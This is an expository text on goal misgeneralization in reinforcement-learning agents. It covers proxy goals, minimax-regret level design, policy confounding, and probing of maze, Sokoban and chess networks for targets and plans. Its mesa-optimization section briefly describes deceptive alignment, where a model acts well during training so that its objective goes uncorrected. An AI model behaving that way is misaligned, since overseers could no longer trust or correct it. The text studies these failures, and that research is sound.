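The right-hand column is the harder test because no two-stage agents were used in the fitting. Latent policy gradients still had about half the error of assuming equal probabilities. The model also predicted agents trained with distractors almost as well when it was fitted only to agents trained without them. Some error was unavoidable for any model that adds up a value for each feature. Fitting these values separately to each agent's own choices still left an error of 0.125.

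The model that considers only the last stage did poorly, which is good evidence that earlier goals still matter. The evidence that their order matters is weaker, because the model that ignores order did nearly as well as the sequential model. In the illustration, training on both goals at once would give cross and diamond the same value, about 3.3, and the agent would choose the red cross and the red diamond equally often. The sequential model predicts that the agent would choose the red cross 69% of the time, which is only a moderate difference. Half of the 96 two-stage agents in the first analysis had goals with no feature in common, and eight trained on the same goal twice, so order could have had a strong effect on only 40 of them. The experimenters conclude that order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation, and that their model may not yet describe these effects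 properly.

The model picked the right favourite in 88% of clear-cut pairs when the experimenters included episodes that ended with neither object, and in 79% when they removed those episodes and compared only the two objects.

All of these results come from one network architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of toy maze, with at most two stages of training. Each training sequence was also run with only one random seed. This is a serious limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the same training procedure can produce agents with different preferences. For any one of the 298 agents, we can't separate the effect of its training history from chance. The averages are more reliable, because many sequences differ in only one feature and can partly substitute for repeated runs. The experimenters suggest that much longer training might weaken the effects of salience and of earlier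 goals, but they did not test this.

### Why early values persist

In latent policy gradients, an agent can keep an old value even after learning its new task perfectly. If the second-stage mazes contain no crosses, an agent that is attracted to crosses loses no reward, so no update removes the attraction. Adding a distractor gives the slope of J an extra term that lowers the value of the distractor's features, in proportion to how likely the agent is to go to the distractor. For example, placing a blue cross in the second-stage mazes as a distractor would reduce the value of crosses.

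The experimenters link persistence to a known weakness of reinforcement learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that agents can fit their earliest experience so closely that they fail to learn from what comes later. In their most extreme test, they updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, and the robot did not recover even after collecting almost a million more. In a second test, an agent that had received too many updates performed badly, but a fresh network learned quickly from the data this agent had collected, so the data were good enough and the trained network could no longer use them. Performance improved when they periodically reset the last layers, or in some cases the whole network, and kept the stored data.

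The maze agents, by contrast, often performed worse when the goal changed but recovered quickly, so they could still learn. They acquired the new goal and kept the old one. The primacy bias may help the old goal persist, but it isn't needed to explain the persistence. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that recent explanations of the bias have moved from early overfitting towards measurable causes such as dead neurons and growth in the size of the weights.

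Inhibition has a closer parallel in animal learning, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that already associates one cue with food sometimes fails to learn a new cue that predicts the food equally well, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions. In the standard model of blocking, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, animals learn from the gap between the outcome and what all the cues together predict. Latent policy gradients explain the diamond in the illustration the same way. It gained less value because red had already closed part of the gap.

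Early training does not always protect a network against learning a new shortcut later. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image classifiers relied less on texture if it had been a poor guide to the answer early in training, but further training on pictures where texture was a good guide quickly removed that advantage. If agents behave similarly, a designer could not assume that training in the intended goal first would prevent the agent from learning proxies later.

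## How many counterexamples training needs

An agent gives up a proxy goal only if pursuing it reduces the agent's reward somewhere in training. Levels where this happens are called distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of distinguishing levels in three maze games and found that ordinary training sometimes needed about 10%. They also proved that training with a correct reward function can leave a proxy goal in place when distinguishing levels are rare, and they tested a method that seeks out the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible.

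If no training level distinguishes between two goals, reward cannot determine which one the agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for any training process that may return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training.

### Which levels count

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C.

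For the robot that learned to head for the corner of the maze, a maze with the charger in the corner is non-distinguishing, because every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the charger. When the charger is elsewhere, five steps from where the robot starts, the best return at a discount rate of 0.9 is about 0.66. A robot that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0, so this maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.66.

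Moving the charger does not always help. If walls cut the robot off from the charger, every policy earns 0 and the maze is non-distinguishing. If walls cut the robot off from the corner instead, every policy does equally well on the proxy, including one that avoids the charger, so the maze counts as distinguishing. Even then, a corner-seeking robot might still wander onto the charger and lose no reward.

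### What a rare failure costs

Let α (alpha) be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy does as well as possible on the other levels. On the distinguishing ones it loses at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore

loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

If 1% of levels are distinguishing levels, failing all of them lowers average return by at most 0.01. An agent that seeks the charger but gets lost in one maze out of 50 loses 0.02, so its average return is lower.

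Real training stops short of the optimum, so in Theorem 1 any policy within ε (epsilon) of the best average return counts as near-optimal. If α is at most ε, some policy that follows the proxy is near-optimal in training but loses more than βC after deployment, where β (beta) is the share of distinguishing levels there. For example, if ε is 0.01, C is 0.6 and every deployment level is distinguishing, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.6 after deployment.

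The theorem shows that such a policy qualifies as near-optimal, but not that training will find it. A policy with the intended goal also qualifies, and which one training finds depends on the inductive biases and chance that determine which feature an agent follows. Raising α above ε does not guarantee that an agent is safe either. If 5% of levels are distinguishing (α = 0.05) and the slack ε is 0.01, a policy that fails completely on a fifth of those levels is still near-optimal.

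### Choosing levels by regret

Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the policy's return there. A corner-seeking robot has no regret when the charger is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. In *minimax expected regret* training, a program called the adversary chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret, while the agent learns to minimize it. Such methods are part of a field called *unsupervised environment design*.

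In the example where 1% of levels are distinguishing, random sampling gives the corner-seeking policy an average regret of at most 0.01. An adversary can choose only distinguishing levels, which raises the average regret to as much as 1.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Theorem 2 guarantees that a policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment, so its return there is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee doesn't depend on the share α, because the adversary can choose levels regardless of how common they are. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee by the size of its error. If it finds levels whose regret is within 0.2 of the worst, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.21.

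An adversary that selected levels only for low returns would not work, because it could select unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the cheese maze, around 80% of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents did not learn to solve even the ordinary levels.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose a robot must enter one of two closed rooms without knowing which holds the charger. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. If the robot has a regret of 0.4 in open mazes because it often ignores the charger, the adversary keeps choosing the closed rooms, and the robot doesn't train in the mazes, where it could improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024)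 showed that learning does stall this way, and proposed a method that keeps improving the agent on the remaining levels.

### Tests in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of Langosco and colleagues' games as simpler grid worlds so they could control the share of distinguishing levels exactly. They trained convolutional networks with PPO as the agents, for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in the third.

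| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means *domain randomization*, which draws each batch of levels from a fixed mixture. Below the thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, so their low returns on those levels came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from incompetence.

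The experimenters compared this with two methods that select levels by regret. Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. It alternates between estimating the agent's regret on new levels drawn from the same mixture and training the agent on levels already in the buffer. It keeps levels with high regret and discards the others. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it replays, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

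In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of those drawn, while domain randomization failed. The most powerful combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Under the paper's settings, a run at that share in the cheese games would have drawn about 15 distinguishing levels, so nearly all the other distinguishing levels in the buffer must have been edited copies.

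The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long to run, because estimating regret requires extra play. However, training domain randomization for longer was not enough to match them. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

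The thresholds also depend on how easily the agent can see the proxy. The experimenters had made the dish more salient by giving it six channels in the agent's input and the cheese only one. When they cut the dish to one channel, all the methods resisted misgeneralization to some extent, even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding channels made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. So no single percentage of distinguishing levels is enough for every task, and a designer who does not know what the proxy is cannot tell how salient it is.

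Some of the apparent successes were incomplete. The experimenters took one trained agent from each set-up in Cheese in the Corner and tested it with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Several agents did not reliably collect the cheese in some of those positions.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which a designer usually does not know. For Keys and Chests, the experimenters had to check 21,600 possible orders of collection per level to find it. They therefore also tested an estimate that doesn't require the best possible return. It subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return the agent has ever achieved there.

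With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. If it hoards keys and opens exactly one of three reachable chests on every attempt, its best return equals its average, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is close to 2. In ordinary levels, which have ten chests, the agent sometimes has a lucky run that puts its best return above its average, so these levels look more useful. The adversary did not favour distinguishing levels in this game, and ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have made the problem worse.

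Other scores have related weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that compares the agent's returns with its critic's predictions, and notes that it is heavily biased because those predictions depend on the current policy. Another score, *learnability*, avoids estimating the best return. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, so it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time (*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2025). *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability is 0 for any level the agent currently always fails, even if the level is solvable. An agent that has fully committed to a proxy may always fail the levels it most needs to train on, and the score would then discard them.

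Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to find out what return is achievable. This would help only if the second agent did not learn the same proxy, because two agents that both ignore the cheese would show no gap in return. *TRACED* (2025) instead adds a term for errors in predicting the result of an action. It proves that, with the right weight on this term, the estimate has a tighter worst-case error bound than the critic-based score alone. None of this shows that the estimate would find the distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests.

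### Habits that remove counterexamples

In the cases so far, the designer sets the share of distinguishing levels. Within a level, however, the agent's own behaviour determines which situations it meets, and a skilled agent meets fewer of the ones that would correct it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the result *policy confounding*.

One example is a maze with two exits, one green and one purple. A signal at the start shows which exit gives a reward of +1; the other gives −1. An untrained agent wanders, so it has to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location alone predicts the right exit, so the network can forget the signal without losing reward.

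The formal definition compares observation with intervention. Let Φ (phi) stand for the information that the network retains, here the agent's location. The policy confounds Φ if, for some action a,

R(Φ, a) ≠ R(do(Φ), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs when predicting the next situation. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent reaches the location by its usual route. The right side is the reward when someone places it there, whatever the signal was. At the green exit the left side is always +1, but the right side can be +1 or −1.

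To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. PPO agents got better at the icy maze early in training, then got worse as they settled into their preferred routes. PPO updates a policy only on that policy's own recent experience. The team also trained agents with DQN, which stores past experience and reuses it. DQN agents that stored their last 100,000 steps handled the ice well, but those that stored only the last 10,000 got worse over time. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but this was not enough in a second maze.

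That second maze is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent earns a reward for reaching the door with the key. In training it starts near the key, so it almost always has the key when it reaches the last cell. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how often it arrives without the key, for a version of the task in which the agent can see whether it has it.

| Chance of making the best move | Visits to the last cell without the key | Advantage of going to the door without the key | Advantage of going to the door with the key |
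|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | −0.695 | 0.305 |
| 60% | 6.9% | −0.882 | 0.118 |
| 70% | 1.8% | −0.960 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 0.3% | −0.985 | 0.015 |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | −0.994 | 0.006 |

The counterexamples disappeared because the agent improved, not because the corridor changed. An agent that ignores the key will still walk to the door when a test starts it in the last cell.

The last two columns suggest a partial remedy, which is to train on advantages instead of raw returns. The *advantage* of a move is the return that follows it minus the critic's estimate for the situation. If that estimate depends only on location, it averages over visits with and without the key. The return from a rare failure therefore falls far below the estimate and produces a large correction, while a routine success produces almost none. With raw returns, a failed attempt with a return of 0 produces no correction.

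In three small grid worlds, agents handled the unfamiliar routes well when trained on advantages but not when trained on raw returns. PPO normally uses advantages, but most implementations rescale them within each batch, which removes the effect. Suau suspects that this explains the earlier PPO failures, and rescaling brought the failure back in the key corridor. He makes no claim about larger tasks, since these worlds were built to expose the problem. Large corrections also cannot help in situations the agent no longer visits.

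Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat such habits as shortcuts in the policy rather than as learned goals, but the loss of counterexamples matters for both. A fixed set of human examples stays the same throughout training, whereas a from-scratch agent generates its own data, so its α can fall as its skill grows. An adversary that can change starting positions could restore the missing cases by starting the agent at the door without a key. Self-play, in which the agent's opponent improves along with it, might also provide hard cases.

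### What the remedy assumes

A designer can use regret-based training without knowing the proxy goal or recognising distinguishing levels, but the reward function must be right in those levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. This condition is hard to meet because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations. If the reward function is wrong there, the adversary calculates regret from incorrect rewards. In the CoastRunners boat race, for example, it would favour courses where the agent was missing chances to circle and hit targets, and training would strengthen the behaviour the designer did not want.

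The agent must also be able to train in the rare cases. Theorem 2 covers only the levels available to the adversary. In one extra experiment, ACCEL produced the intended goal even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, but only because the experimenters let its edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. For tasks outside a game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training in simulators or learned world models. If every accessible level is non-distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

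They expect the method to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing the rare levels. But the adversary would still need a correct reward function and somewhere to rehearse. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent had a correct reward function but nowhere to rehearse, so it encountered its counterexample only by clearing the forest.

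## What has been found inside trained networks

Watching an agent in test levels shows where it goes but often not why. Either a goal or a habit of moving right could explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues the goal optimally. Researchers have therefore also looked at activations, the numbers a network computes from each observation.

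They might find three different things there:

- **A represented target.** The activations carry the target's location, and the agent's behaviour depends on them.
- **A plan.** The network works out future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.
- **A swappable objective.** One part of the network sets what the rest pursues, so changing that part would turn the same skills to a different end.

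A robot that moves towards any charger in view represents a target without planning. A robot that works out a route to the charger before it moves also plans. If an engineer could change a few numbers and make that robot plan routes to the door instead, it would have a swappable objective.

### The maze network's cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 block of cells, not just in the corner.

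When the cheese was elsewhere, this agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places forked, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. An agent that chose only by route length would ignore the straight-line distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit. They conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues.

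A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the map of the maze. The team inspected these by eye and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those the network had computed for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese.

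Next, they set a single activation in one cheese channel to a high value and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it sometimes ignored the edit, especially when the chosen place was far from its usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 cheese channels worked slightly better, but not as well as moving the real cheese, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

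The researchers also tried to weaken or strengthen each goal. They measured how the layer's activations differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. When they made a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

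These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents a target. They did not test for a planned route, and they give only limited support for a swappable objective. Mini and colleagues call the goal representations "retargetable", but activating a cheese channel in a new place has much the same effect as moving the cheese in the picture, so the agent may still be seeking cheese in the wrong place. Since cheese was the only object that earned reward in training, a high activation could mean either "cheese is here" or "go here", and the edits do not distinguish between the two.

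### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays the game well. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, and the version that later researchers studied runs its three layers three times before each move. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

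In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for the plans themselves. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

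The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a short route was blocked, a longer one replaced it. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

A common objection is that probes find what researchers train them to find. A probe might work out the route itself, using the activations only as a copy of the board. Bush and colleagues made this unlikely by using probes with only 160 adjustable numbers and showing that probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse. But a network can contain information that it never uses, and no probe score can rule this out. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

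Bush and colleagues edited the agent's activations in 200 levels where it could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in 200 more where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The edits made the activations represent "never" on squares along the short route and the first step of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, 98.8% of edits to the agent's route and 80.6% of edits to the box's route succeeded, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size.

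The team had built these simple levels by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels of the network hold the plan, so the researchers could edit the plan without a probe. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often edits could redirect the agent. Prediction is measured by F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. For the edits, the researchers tried every alternative in each case and counted a success if any one worked. The success rates for a single alternative were lower, at 49.3% instead of 82.5% for the box-direction probe and 7.1% instead of 20.7% for the agent-direction probe.

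| What the researchers predicted or edited | Prediction by the probe | Successful edits using the probe | Successful edits to the channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 15.1% | Not listed |
| Next target | 54.3 | 13.2% | Not listed |

The "next box" probe shows that the objection is justified, because it predicted fairly well but edits based on it rarely changed what the agent did. The probe for the agent's direction had the same problem, and editing the channels directly worked much better. The 2025 paper explains that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Even the direct edits to the agent's direction succeeded only about half the time, because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

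### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory by hand and classed 59 of them as path channels. Most of these represent one direction of movement, and a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from that square. To test the classification, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

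The network starts a route in its first layers, which activate path channels next to the boxes and targets. Small groups of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen each path square by square, forward from a box or backward from a target. They tend to extend it in a straight line and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can form. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

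The plan extension kernels encode which square each move leads to, so the network has learned part of a world model that its designers did not build in. The team used this description to modify the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After they multiplied the weights in these kernels by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They studied one trained network in detail and found the same kinds of components in four others.

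Planning also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step slightly lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that an agent trained from scratch can learn to plan without a built-in planner. Bush and colleagues also report planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The edits in these experiments changed the agent's plan but not its objective. An agent forced onto the long route still put the boxes on the targets. When the 2024 team stopped enforcing a poor plan,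 the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that takes one board position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could test them one square at a time.

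"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should already matter when the network is choosing the first move.

To test this, they replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. Replacing them at the third move's landing square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the square altered on the board and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to about 37%.

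They also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number there to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the probe's accuracy came from what the trained network had learned.

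Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

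The result for Leela's network is less surprising than the planning found in the Sokoban network, which learned from reward alone. Leela's network learned to imitate the choices of an earlier version that used tree search, so its training examples already contained the results of looking ahead.

Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, look-ahead was working normally.

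The correct move was usually part of a line that sacrificed a piece, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to favour safe play. They edited the activations in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that it had failed before the edit and failed 129 that it had solved.

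The training objective did not cause these errors. When the team ran Leela's training search on the 8,648 puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network's value output also rated the correct move above the move the network chose in 97.0% of cases. Preferring safety probably works well in most training games and fails in rare positions that call for a sacrifice. As with CoinRun, a tendency that training had rewarded overrode the intended behaviour, but here the network had already found the correct move internally.

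Leela's network represents future moves and uses them, and Cruz's results suggest that it does some planning. The experiments did not isolate an objective, such as checkmating the opponent, that a researcher could replace with another.

### Mesa-optimization

Training is a form of optimization, because it adjusts the weights to improve a score. A network that has to handle many situations may do better by searching for good answers itself than by memorizing one for each situation. Hubinger and colleagues named a network that searches in this way a *mesa-optimizer* in 2019. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a mesa-optimizer's objective, like a proxy goal, has to agree with the training objective only on the training data.

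A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective could be worse than an agent with a bad habit, because it could find new ways to pursue that objective in unfamiliar situations. Another worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands that it is being trained and behaves well so that training will not change its objective. The Sokoban and chess results provide little evidence about deceptive alignment, since those networks observe only a game board.

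Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the Sokoban network shows mesa-optimizers exist among agents. The network plans internally, and they interpret its path activations as a learned value function because these activations spread the influence of targets and obstacles along a route and determine which of several competing routes the network takes. This value function differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for each step and adds 1 for putting a box on a target, so ten wasted steps cancel out one box. The path activations do not measure a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the team used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the mismatch as benign.

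The evidence for the planner is much stronger than the evidence for the objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The 2025 team found that routes compete, which is a kind of selection, but the route with the stronger activation wins, and that may not be the route with the higher return.

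The network therefore counts as a mesa-optimizer if the definition requires only planning towards an end. The case is weaker if the planner must also use a separate objective, because the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be part of the same weights that start and stop the paths.

None of these networks clearly plans towards a seriously wrong objective. The maze network pursued the wrong place, but its researchers did not show that it plans. The Sokoban network plans, but its objective is nearly right. Leela's look-ahead found the correct move, but a learned preference for safety overrode it, so the failure did not come from planning towards the wrong objective.

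Researchers could test whether the Sokoban network's objective is separate from its planner by changing the first layers so that backward paths start from another feature of the board, such as a corner, and leaving the plan extension kernels unchanged. If the agent then planned routes to corners and pushed the boxes there, it would be using the same planner for a new objective. If it pushed boxes aimlessly, its planning would probably depend on the objective it had learned in training.

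## Search and learned models in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero plan with a tree search written by their designers, whereas the Sokoban network had to learn to plan during training. In principle, the search can overcome a bad habit, because some of the move sequences it tries may lead to the coin that an agent acting on habit would miss. Whether it does depends on how the search evaluates those sequences, and in both programs a network supplies much of the evaluation.

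### Self-play and search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a policy, p, and a value, v, which predicts the outcome of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The program learns by playing both sides of every game.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network estimates the value of the new position, and the search includes that value in the running average for every move along the way. If the new position ends the game, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

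At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest score. Silver and colleagues describe the rule in words, and Schrittwieser and colleagues print the version that MuZero uses:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives that move. N(a) counts the simulations that have tried the move, and N counts those that have tried any move from this position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.29 after 800 simulations. A move with a high probability gets a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks each time a simulation tries the move. The search therefore begins with the moves that have high probability under the policy and gradually shifts to those with high average values.

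The share of simulations that began with each move gives a second, better-informed policy, π. If 600 of the 800 began with the same move, π gives it a probability of 0.75. AlphaZero draws its real move from π, and when the game is over the rules determine the outcome z. Training then adjusts the weights θ (theta) to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to predict the outcome. If the network gave a position 0.4 and the player went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second term trains the policy to give high probability to the moves that the search ranked highest, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which then provides better training data. In chess, this cycle ran for nine hours and 44 million games.

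AlphaZero's search applies the exact rules of the game to determine what each move leads to, when a game ends and who has won, so these parts of the process cannot introduce a wrong goal. But the value output evaluates every unfinished position, and it could have learned a proxy, such as having more pieces than the opponent. The program would then favour moves that keep its pieces whenever the end of the game was too far away for the search to reach. Training counteracts this because each time the program loses despite having more pieces, it learns to assign a lower value to the positions that led to the loss.

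Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions protects AlphaZero from errors in the network because the errors tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead carry the largest error through to the choice of move. Averaging works for scattered errors, but it does not remove the errors a proxy produces, which are in the same direction wherever the proxy applies.

The policy output can also encode a wrong goal, because the search spends most of its simulations on moves to which the policy assigns a high probability. In training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities for the first move of each search, so the search occasionally tries moves to which the policy has learned to assign a low probability.

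### MuZero's learned rules

AlphaZero needs a program that supplies the rules of the game. MuZero replaces that program with three learned functions. The representation function turns past observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function gives a policy and a value for each hidden state. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but it moves through hidden states instead of board positions.

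| What the search needs to know | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What a move leads to | Rules | Learned |
| Which moves are legal | Rules | Rules for the first move, learned after that |
| Whether the game is over, and who won | Rules | Learned |
| Reward along the way | None in board games | Learned in Atari, not trained in board games |
| Value of an unfinished position | Learned | Learned |
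| Which moves to try first | Learned | Learned |

Each "learned" entry marks a component that could contain a wrong goal or an error that helps one persist. In chess, AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to score checkmate as a win. MuZero's search uses the network's value output even at checkmate, so its goal is entirely in the network.
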